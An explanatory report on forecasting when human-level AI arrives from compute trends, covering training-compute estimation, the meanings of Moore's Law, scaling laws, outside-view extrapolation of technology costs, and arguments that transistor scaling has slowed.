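# Moore's Law, the scaling hypothesis and the outside-view evidence on when human-level AI arrives

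## What is being forecast: compute, Moore's Law, scaling and the outside view

Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people. Nobody can measure directly how far away it is, so many forecasters start from *compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into building AI models. They argue that the compute available for AI has grown quickly for years and will keep growing, and that models become more capable as developers put more compute into them. If so, forecasters can estimate how much compute human-level AI would take and project roughly when that much will be available.

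A forecast based on this argument needs two separate claims to hold. The first is that computation will keep getting cheaper, which depends on factories, chip designs, electricity and money. People often loosely call this Moore's Law, after an observation that the engineer Gordon Moore made about computer chips in 1965. The second is that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, keep improving as developers enlarge them. The strong form of this claim, the *scaling hypothesis*, is that enlarging known kinds of neural network, with more data and compute, is enough to reach human-level AI. Either claim could hold without the other. Computation could get cheaper for another thirty years while models stopped improving, or scale could be all that AI needs, but in an amount that nobody can afford.

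### Counting compute

Compute is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A model's *training compute* is the total FLOP used to train it, while a chip's speed is the FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s). If a FLOP is a brick, training compute is the number of bricks in the finished wall, and chip speed is the number a worker lays in an hour. Training totals run to more than twenty digits, so people compare them in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. A million is three orders of magnitude larger than a thousand.

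Developers often don't publish their training compute, but outsiders can work it out from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, gives the identity:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed actually used × training time

For the wall, that would be workers × bricks per hour × share of the day spent laying bricks × hours on site. The third factor, utilization, is needed because manufacturers quote a peak speed that chips rarely reach. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the organisation's database, gives 30–50% as the typical range for large training runs. The guide's example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020 that took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. With a peak of 125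 trillion FLOP/s, an assumed utilization of 30% and 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" could be off by a factor of three either way.

Chips also differ, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, units of capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists the largest known AI data centre at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. Because of this *lead time*, the delay between deciding on a computing project and being able to use it, next year's capacity depends on orders already placed.

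The identity also has a money form:

training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

The second term depends heavily on *price-performance*, the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. It also depends on how long the buyer runs the chips and how fully they use them. The two forms describe the same total but highlight different limits. Price-performance depends on engineering, and spending depends on how much investors will provide.

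For leading models since 2018, Epoch AI estimated that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and speed per chip 1.41-fold. These factors multiply to give the yearly growth in training compute, and faster chips were the smallest of the three sources.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Some writers give growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. If a quantity multiplies by *g* each year, it doubles after *T* years, where *g* to the power *T* equals 2. Taking logarithms gives

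doubling time = ln 2 / ln *g*

A savings account that pays 7% annual interest has *g* = 1.07 and doubles in a little over ten years. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, so it doubles every 0.693 / 0.399 = 1.7 years. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so it doubles every 0.693 / 1.609 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. At these rates, performance per dollar would grow by a factor of about 54 over ten years, and training compute by a factor of nearly ten million. Both rates are averages of uneven growth. For example, performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

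The same algebra turns the whole forecasting argument into one line. Suppose human-level AI needs *N* times the compute of today's largest training run. If growth holds steady, the wait is

years to arrival = ln *N* / ln *g*

If *N* is 1,000, a number chosen only for illustration, the wait is 4.3 years at fivefold annual growth and 17 years at 1.49-fold growth, which is what better chips alone would deliver on a flat budget. The growth rate *g* comes from the first claim and *N* from the second. Errors in *N* matter less when growth is faster. A forecaster who gets *N* wrong by a factor of ten misses the date by 1.4 years at the higher rate and by almost six at the lower one. But if the scaling hypothesis is false, there may be no *N*, and then no growth rate produces a date.

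### Four things called Moore's Law

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, forecast the number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past a certain point more of the chips come out faulty and the cost per component rises again. Moore put the cheapest number at about 50 in 1965, observed that it had been doubling every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Moore's Law in the strict sense is this two-year doubling of the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip, which is growth of 1.41-fold a year.

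People also use the name "Moore's Law" for trends in the cost per transistor, the energy per operation, and price-performance, which is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. The number of transistors per chip can rise in a year when the cost per transistor also rises.

*The Transistor Cliff* (Constantin, 2023) reports that the number of transistors per chip was still rising, although the cost of each had stopped falling around 2011. Price-performance can still improve because designers can arrange the same transistors to suit the arithmetic that AI needs. *What is Moore's Law?* (Roser, Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) points to work by Jonathan Koomey and colleagues on the electrical efficiency of computing. Energy per operation matters most where the power supply is fixed, since it then determines how much computing a site can do. Wikipedia's article *Moore's law* traces the popular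 18-month doubling time to David House, an Intel executive who in 1975 was forecasting chip performance, not transistor count.

Price-performance is the most useful of the four for AI forecasts, and the record of falling computing costs goes back much further than the AI boom. But none of the four is the same as training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, or fourfold a year, far faster than Moore's Law. Developers made up the difference by spending more money to run more chips for longer.

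### From compute to capability

A language model first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Its *pretraining loss* is its average prediction error, so better predictions give a lower loss. The loss is usually defined as the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely words, and to a loss of ln 10, about 2.3.

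A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, as a function of model size, data or compute. In the 2020 OpenAI result that Constantin describes, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Constantin adds that it is hard to say what that reduction means for how powerful a model is. Getting from a scaling law to the scaling hypothesis therefore requires a further argument that lower error in predicting text leads to the ability to do people's work. The *time horizon* is an attempt to measure capability more directly. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes with a stated success rate.

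Algorithms also improve over time, reducing the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. This reduction is called *algorithmic progress*, and multiplying physical compute by the efficiency gain gives *effective compute*. If better methods halved the compute needed every year while physical compute grew fivefold, effective compute would grow tenfold a year, and the thousandfold gap in the earlier example would close in three years instead of 4.3.

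### Inside and outside views

A forecaster can study the causes at work in a particular case, or ignore them and ask how similar cases turned out. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gives the standard illustration. In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum about judgement and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a draft, and the answers ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up. He could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten, and he rated this team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

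The written estimates were an *inside view*, a forecast made from the details of the case at hand. The expert's second answer was an *outside view*, made from the record of similar cases, and the other curriculum teams were its *reference class*. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman treats the outside view's estimate as a baseline to adjust. Someone guessing the height of an unknown woman in New York should start from the city's average, then raise the guess after learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team.

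Kahneman calls the accuracy of the expert's forecast a fluke, and he recommends the outside view only "if the reference class is properly chosen". That choice was easy for curricula, but human-level AI has no past cases, so a forecaster has to choose a class that seems similar, such as earlier predictions about AI, the spread of electricity, or other technologies whose costs fell steadily for decades. Each class has its own baseline, and researchers disagree about which one fits.

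Kahneman's team had also extrapolated from the time their first two chapters had taken, but those chapters were easier than the rest, and the team's commitment was probably at its peak when they wrote them. Extrapolating from the last six years of the compute curve risks the same mistake. A forecaster taking the outside view would check how long equally steep curves have lasted elsewhere.

### What counts as human-level AI

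Forecasters define human-level AI by tasks, by whole jobs or by its effect on the economy. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) used the first two definitions in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey with a lower threshold, which required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

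Several newer forecasts leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a standing panel of specialists and of generalists with strong forecasting records. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* includes results from an open survey the year before. The same group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts something narrower, the automation of AI research.

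| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that such AI exists |
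| AI Futures Project, open survey | Every cognitive task, better than humans | 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI research, well enough that a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team working without AI | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |

Some of this spread is expected because some tests demand more than others. A test that requires wiring a house as well as writing software is harder to pass than one that requires only writing software, and a cost ceiling can delay the date when a working system qualifies. Different people also answered at different times, so the table can't isolate the effect of the definition.

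The 69-year gap between the two rows from Grace and colleagues is harder to explain. The respondents came from the same population, and an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treat the occupations question as one about economic deployment. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", which rules out that reading, though some respondents may have misread the question that way. Grace and colleagues mention this possibility and two others. Only the tasks question came with an assumption that science would continue undisrupted, and only the occupations question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. They don't know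 which explanation is right. Phrasing also affected answers about the same milestone. Respondents who were asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of the tasks milestone 17 years away, while those who were asked for probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. A survey median is therefore uncertain by a decade or more because of how the question is asked.

Tests of economic effect come later still. The usual term is *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some forecasters define this concretely as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, it is deployed in ordinary products and work, and it measurably affects society. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first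 adopted electricity. AI may spread faster, since software doesn't require rewiring factories and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But a forecast based on training compute can date only the first stage, because the other two depend on how quickly firms, regulators and customers move.

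## The case that computation will keep getting cheaper

People who expect computation to keep getting cheaper argue mainly from the historical record. The price-performance of computers has risen for about eighty years, through several changes of technology. Simple extrapolation also predicts costs fairly well in many other industries, and engineers who predicted that progress in chips was about to stop have usually been too early. This outside-view argument doesn't require knowing which invention will bring the next improvement, so its strength depends on how long and varied the record is.

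### Moore's two forecasts

The most famous of these extrapolations started from very few data points. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that the first was a single transistor from 1959 and the last was a chip with about 60 components that his laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor was preparing to release in 1965. The few products in between lay close to a line on which the number of components doubled every year. *Electronics* magazine had asked him for a ten-year forecast, so he extended the line by ten years, predicting roughly a thousandfold increase in components per chip.

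Critics doubted that manufacturers could make integrated circuits in quantity. Only 10 to 20% of transistors worked at the time, and the critics multiplied the odds for each transistor on a circuit. At 20%, all eight transistors on a small circuit would work about three times in a million. But by 1965, according to Moore's original article, ordinary integrated circuits had yields comparable to those of single transistors. Moore saw no physical barrier to making every chip work, but packaging cost so much more than the silicon that manufacturers had little reason to pay for the engineering needed to raise yields.

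Ten years later, a chip had reached the predicted 65,000 components, but it was a charge-coupled device (CCD), an unusual kind of memory. According to the Electrochemical Society, the largest memory chip in general use had less than half as many transistors.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into its sources. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had raised density about 32-fold, which together gave a factor of 640. Total growth was about 65,000-fold, so a factor of about 100 remained. Moore credited it to "device and circuit cleverness", which mostly meant reclaiming space that earlier designs had wasted. Charge-coupled devices (CCDs) had almost no wasted space left, so he expected at most another factor of four from this source. It had accounted for nearly half of the doublings since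 1959, which Moore rounded to half, so he forecast that doublings would slow from every year to every two years.

Moore predicted that the slowdown would not begin until about 1980 because he knew that Intel, which he had co-founded, was developing larger CCD memories. But alpha particles from the packaging erased stored bits, so Intel abandoned the product, and the slower rate began immediately. "I knew too much," Moore wrote in 2006. His analysis of causes had led him to roughly the right long-run rate, but he got the start date wrong because of what he knew about one product.

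Moore also explained why the trend lasted. Chip companies in effect sell area, and the price of finished silicon had stayed near a billion dollars an acre for his whole career. A company that fits twice as many transistors on an acre can sell each one for about half as much, so a company that falls behind loses on both cost and performance. Manufacturers noticed that a new process arrived about every three years, and they began to introduce one every two years to get ahead of each other. This competition is a reason to expect the trend to persist. But companies can keep this pace only while sales pay for the factories, and Moore observed that equipment costs were rising faster than the industry's revenue. He also gave a humorous example of how badly a trend line can mislead. In 1975 he had said that wafers would keep growing, and a colleague calculated that this implied 57-inch wafers by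 2000. The industry was using 12-inch wafers when Moore wrote in 2006.

### The longer record of computing costs

Chips cover only part of the history of computing. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares 253 computing devices, from mechanical adding machines through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to microprocessors, with a person calculating by hand. One unit of computing power is roughly the speed of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. In 2006 dollars, a million units cost about $500 by hand and about $6 × 10⁻¹¹ by 2006, a fall by a factor of roughly seven trillion.

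That fall was far from even. Nordhaus fitted a separate rate to each decade after 1945. Converted to ordinary annual growth, his rates are:

| Period | Yearly growth in computing power per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Under 1% | Over a century |
| 1945–55 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 110% | 0.9 years |
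| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

The early rows matter most for extrapolation. The amount of computation a dollar could buy was already growing by 50% a year when computers ran on vacuum tubes, more than a decade before anyone made an integrated circuit. The decline in cost therefore doesn't depend on shrinking transistors, and could continue by other means if shrinking stopped.

The measurements have weaknesses. No single test can compare an adding machine with a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several, from addition speed to suites of complex programs. For 1992–2002, his index showed growth of 86% a year, while a popular benchmark for personal computers showed 68%. He suspected that his index nevertheless understates growth over the long run, because modern machines do things that no earlier machine could do at any price.

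The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew a bolder conclusion from similar data. He argued that integrated circuits are the fifth technology in a chain that began with electromechanical calculators around 1900, and that price-performance has risen along a smooth, slightly accelerating exponential throughout. A speaker at an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) described how such a chain would work. Each technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially and then levelling off, at which point a new one takes over. Transistors, for example, replaced vacuum tubes once engineers could shrink the tubes no further.

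Nordhaus's data contradict the smooth curve. Costs barely fell before the Second World War, and his best estimate is that the trend broke sharply in 1944. Growth then varied from 24% to 110% a year, with both extremes in the age of the microprocessor. Kurzweil also assembled his chain of technologies in hindsight, so it includes only those that succeeded. It contains only four handovers from one technology to the next, and none of them indicates how long it might take for another successor to arrive.

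### Testing extrapolation on other technologies

Computing could be a special case, so researchers have tested the same kind of forecast on a wider range of technologies. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, gathered cost and production records for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each covering 10 to 39 years. They used *hindcasting*. For each past year, they fitted a formula only to the data available by then and compared its forecast with what happened next.

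One of their formulas was a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. In it, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' forecasts nearly always erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

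Moore's law and Wright's law agree because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows as *e*^(*gt*), and cost falls as production to the power −*w*, then cost falls as *e*^(−*wgt*), which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of *wg*. The laws would give different forecasts only if production growth changed sharply, as it has for AI chips. If Wright's law is closer to the truth, the AI boom should make chips cheaper, and a slump in orders would slow the fall in cost. A forecaster using Wright's law would still have to decide whether to count only AI chips or everything the same factories make. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the equipment that makes hydrogen from water, found that modelling choices of this kind can change a forecast materially even with the same learning rate.

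Under every formula, errors were larger for forecasts further into the future. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of five (0.4 to 11 cents).

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this widening. They model the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a *random walk with drift*:

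*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

In a random walk, cost changes each year by its usual percentage, *μ*, plus a random shock, *n*. Each change starts from the current cost, so after a bad year, cost is expected to keep changing at its usual rate from the new level. By contrast, a forecaster who fits a trend line assumes that cost will return to the line.

The forecaster estimates *μ* from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it *τ* years from the latest figure. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, the variance of the forecast error is

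*K*² (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate during the forecast. The second comes from misestimating *μ*, an error that repeats every year. The second term is larger than the first when the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

In practice a good year often follows a good year, which makes errors larger. Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the following year, in a proportion *θ*. The variance becomes

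*K*² [(1 + *θ*² + 2*θ*(*m* − 1)/*m*)(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*) − 2*θ*] / (1 + *θ*²)

When *θ* is zero, this reduces to the simpler formula. They checked the fuller formula against more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, at horizons of up to 20 years. With *θ* = 0.63, it matched the observed errors well, while the simpler formula understated the squared errors by about half. At horizons beyond 11 years, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

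Their choice of technologies makes the method look better than it is. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies would be dropped. The tests therefore show how well extrapolation works for technologies that kept improving overall, but are weaker evidence of how often improvement stops.

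Expert judgement, the usual alternative, has a poor record of predicting costs. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues in which forecasts from experience curves like Wright's beat expert estimates for energy technologies.

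### Predictions that the trend would end

Experts have also repeatedly expected chip progress to stop. Many of their predictions concerned optical lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) dates announcements of its end to 1977 and 1986. Classical optics seemed to rule out printing features much smaller than a micrometre. SiliconIndia's *The triumph of modern lithography* recounts that in the 1980s the industry planned to switch to X-rays, which would have required far more expensive equipment. Engineers found ways around the optical limit, and manufacturers were still printing with light in 2014.

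In January 1996 *Scientific American* asked on its cover whether the end of microchip progress was in sight. Pountain (1996), in *Idealog 18*, read the article inside, by the analysts G. Dan Hutcheson and Jerry Hutcheson, as an argument that a limit might be near. But G. Dan Hutcheson wrote in Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated* that the magazine had asked for the case that Moore's Law would continue, and he put his record of forecasts on the subject at 38 to 0. Whether the article counts as a failed prediction therefore depends on which account one accepts.

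Robert Colwell, a director at the American defence research agency DARPA, made a more precise prediction. *Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says* (Merritt, 2013) reported that he gave 2020 as the earliest date for the end of Moore's Law and could be persuaded of 2022. Manufacturers have since put denser processes into production, but density has risen more slowly than a doubling every two years. On that strict definition, Colwell was closer to right than the lithography sceptics. The price-performance of AI chips nevertheless kept rising.

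Optimists have also been badly wrong. In 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, forecast that processors would run at 30 gigahertz by 2010. Clock speeds had doubled roughly every 18 months for about 15 years, so this seemed to be an ordinary extrapolation. But chips began to run too hot, and the exponential growth in clock speeds ended. Intel released a 3.8-gigahertz processor in 2004, and a decade later standard processors still ran at less than twice that speed. Computation kept getting cheaper, because designers used the extra transistors to do more operations in parallel.

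The number of failed predictions should be interpreted with care, because every prediction of the end except the last is bound to fail, and failures would pile up even if the end were close. Mollick (2006) argued that "Moore's Law" is also hard to treat as a single prediction because its meaning has shifted. The failures still justify some scepticism when an engineer names an obstacle without explaining why the usual workarounds won't apply. But to judge whether computation is still getting cheaper, a forecaster needs one fixed measure.

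### The price-performance of AI chips since 2023

Epoch AI provides such a measure for the chips that AI companies buy. For each quarter, its researchers divide the combined peak performance of all chips sold by the total spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance per chip × units sold) / Σ (price per chip × units sold)

The average weights each chip by its share of spending. Performance means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision does not raise a chip's performance.

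The 49% annual growth mentioned earlier is this measure's average from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. Price-performance grew about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. On a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, the average in Epoch AI's data was about 0.9 in the first quarter of 2023, just under 1 in the second quarter of 2024 and 2.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

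Existing chips contributed little to this growth. The H100's score rose only from 0.8 to 1 over the whole period. Buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, whose two main chips scored about 1.8 and 2.3 and accounted for almost four-fifths of spending by the end of 2025. The 49% average therefore depends heavily on one change of generation. It also depends on the method. Fitting a line through all twelve quarters gives 49% a year, while comparing only the first and last gives about 40%.

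The measure's prices cover the chip and its module, but not the rest of the server, the building or the electricity. The measure uses peak speeds, so it doesn't reflect differences in utilization between chips. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. This is one reason a recent Google chip scores 5.9. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, price-performance could jump without any technical progress.

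An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 found slower improvement, with performance per dollar doubling about every two and a half years, or 32% growth a year. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) presents a similar series for processors used to train major AI models. The earlier study counted each processor model once, however few people bought it, and did not adjust for the precision of operations, so differences in method may explain part of the gap. The 49% rate is close to those Nordhaus found for 1945–75 and well below those for 1985–2006.

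### A ten-year forecast

Three years of data are too few for a long forecast, but Epoch AI's analysis also includes a nine-year comparison. Nvidia's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per inflation-adjusted dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. That is also an increase of 49% a year. Farmer and Lafond's method estimates *μ* from only the first and last points, so these two chips give *μ* = ln 1.49 = 0.40 with *m* = 9.

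The size of the yearly shocks, *K*, has to be estimated from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically, with *K* roughly equal to 0.02 + 0.76*μ*. For *μ* = 0.40, that gives a *K* of 0.32, which lies between their figures for transistors (0.24) and computer memory (0.38). Over ten years, with *θ* = 0.63, the formula gives a variance of 37.1 × 0.32², or a standard deviation of 1.95 in the logarithm. The central forecast is *e*^(10 × 0.40), or about 54 times today's price-performance. An outcome one standard deviation away would be higher or lower by a factor of *e*^1.95, or about 7.

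| Years ahead | Central forecast | 68% range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times today's level | 1.1 to 2.1 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| 5 | 7.3 times | 2.3 to 23 | 0.8 to 71 |
| 10 | 54 times | 8 to 380 | 1.2 to 2,500 |

On these assumptions, there is about an 80% chance that a dollar will buy at least ten times as much computing speed in ten years as it does now, and about a 2% chance that it will buy less. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size. The top of even the 68% range is almost 50 times the bottom, and estimating the rate from the 2023–25 series alone would give a 95% range from 0.3 to nearly 10,000 times today's speed per dollar.

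Using the transistor figure for *K* narrows the ten-year 95% range to between 3 and 950. The starting rate may also be too high, because some of the gain since 2016 came from redesigning graphics processors around the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use, a change designers can make only once. The formula can't take such knowledge into account. An engineer who can identify a source of past growth that is running out, as Moore did in 1975, has good reason to lower the whole forecast.

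## The case that Moore's Law has run out

People who think Moore's Law has run out argue that shrinking transistors once made chips faster, cheaper and more power-efficient all at once, but now brings few of these benefits. A transistor's power use stopped falling in proportion to its size in the mid-2000s, its cost stopped falling around 2011, and density now rises slowly. On this view, AI chips have kept improving mainly through design changes that engineers can make only once. A trend fitted to past price-performance would then include gains that can't be repeated, and the central ten-year forecast of a 54-fold improvement would be too high.

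### Why smaller transistors stopped saving power

A transistor uses power mainly when it switches, because each switch fills or empties a tiny store of electric charge. Its power is roughly

power = *C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the number of switches per second. Suppose engineers make every dimension 1.4 times smaller. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, and each has 1.4 times less capacitance. If the engineers also cut the voltage by a factor of 1.4, each transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power changes by (1/1.4) × (1/1.4)² × 1.4, which is about one half. The chip now has twice as many transistors, each using half the power, so it can do 2.8 times as much work per second without running any hotter.

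Engineers call this *Dennard scaling*, after Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues in 1974. It ended because they could no longer keep cutting the supply voltage. A transistor turns off when the voltage on its gate drops below a threshold, but a little current still leaks through. A lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold, and even in an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage grew from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with one-micrometre features to about 10% in chips with features a tenth that size.

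With the voltage fixed, the same shrink leaves each transistor's power unchanged ((1/1.4) × 1.4 = 1), so a chip with twice as many transistors needs twice the power. Even if the clock speed stays the same, the chip needs about 40% more power. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) dates the breakdown to around 2006 and puts the resulting limit on clock speeds at about 4 gigahertz. Intel had already cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004.

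Manufacturers later cut leakage by orders of magnitude with the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, but chips still run at about 0.7 volts. Designers now make chips faster partly by supplying more power. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The fastest chip in 2007 drew 171 watts, and the fastest in 2025 drew 1,100 watts.

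### Transistor counts and density

Moore's Law in the strict sense requires only that manufacturers keep fitting more transistors on a chip, and they continued to do so after Dennard scaling ended. However, they may no longer be doubling the count every two years. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) wrote that Moore's Law is "definitely slowing". He plots the geometric mean of the transistor counts of each year's central processors from 1975 to 2025 and compares the fitted trend with a doubling every two years. The data come from a collection that he and colleagues merged with work at MIT, which made it public on 17 November 2026 (Koomey 2026, *MIT processor database just released*).

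*Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an anonymous automated analysis from The Stochastic Parrot, found a smaller departure. It used Wikipedia's list of microprocessors, where transistor counts doubled every 2.12 years between 1970 and 2026. The doubling time was 2.08 years in the older half of the data and 2.44 in the newer half, but chance could explain the difference. This evidence is weaker than Koomey's because the list mixes increasingly different kinds of product, and recent counts vary so widely that the analysis could miss a moderate slowdown.

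Transistor counts can also rise without the transistors shrinking. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one *die*, or piece of silicon. According to Surf Wiki, the B100 of 2024 has 208 billion, but on two joined dies of 104 billion each, both as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The count per product grew 2.6-fold in two years, faster than Moore's Law, but the count per die grew only 1.3-fold.

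Density figures for new manufacturing processes show the slowdown more directly. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that N2, the latest process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, raises density by a little over 1.15-fold and offers either 15% more speed or 30% less power. At that rate, density would take about five generations to double. Process names like N2 no longer refer to any particular measurement. In the earlier "3-nanometre" generation, neighbouring gates sit about 48 nanometres apart. The industry's 2022 roadmap, which Ho and colleagues cite, projected that this distance would fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If both dimensions shrank that much, density would rise 1.6-fold in 15 years, compared with about 180-fold under Moore's Law.

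Manufacturers can also build upwards. Constantin reports that stacking the two types of transistor in a standard circuit can double density. She also cites a forecast that lithography would reach its limit around 2029, though such forecasts have a long record of being wrong. Stacking avoids that limit but adds manufacturing steps, so denser chips are not necessarily cheaper.

### The rising cost of a transistor

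The cost argument starts from a simple ratio:

cost per transistor = cost of silicon per unit of area / transistors per unit of area

The cost of a given area of silicon held steady throughout Moore's career, so every doubling of density halved the cost of a transistor. Hutcheson (2025) argues in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that this has ended because manufacturing has become so complex that the cost of a given area now rises faster than the number of transistors on it. For example, if a new process fit 15% more transistors on the same area but that area cost 20% more, each transistor would cost about 4% more.

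Hutcheson's conclusion carries extra weight because he had championed Moore's Law for more than 40 years. But he uses a broader definition, in which density matters because it lowers prices and creates demand. He expects manufacturers to keep shrinking transistors and improving materials to make more valuable chips, which AI companies will pay more for. Constantin's figures suggest that the change came well before 2025. The cost of a transistor reached its lowest point with the 28-nanometre generation in 2011, and by the 3-nanometre generation it had risen back to its level of around 2005.

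Each doubling of chip density also takes more research than it used to. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated that doubling density every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling needed on average about 15% more research than the one before. To keep the pace, the industry had to double its research effort roughly every ten years.

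This pattern implies a gradual slowdown when research budgets stop growing. If the number of researchers had stayed fixed from 2014, the next four doublings would have taken between 11 and 12 years instead of eight. The estimate covers only density, so it can't show how quickly designers will run out of ways to arrange transistors for AI, or whether improving price-performance gets harder at the same rate as improving density.

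### The lag in memory

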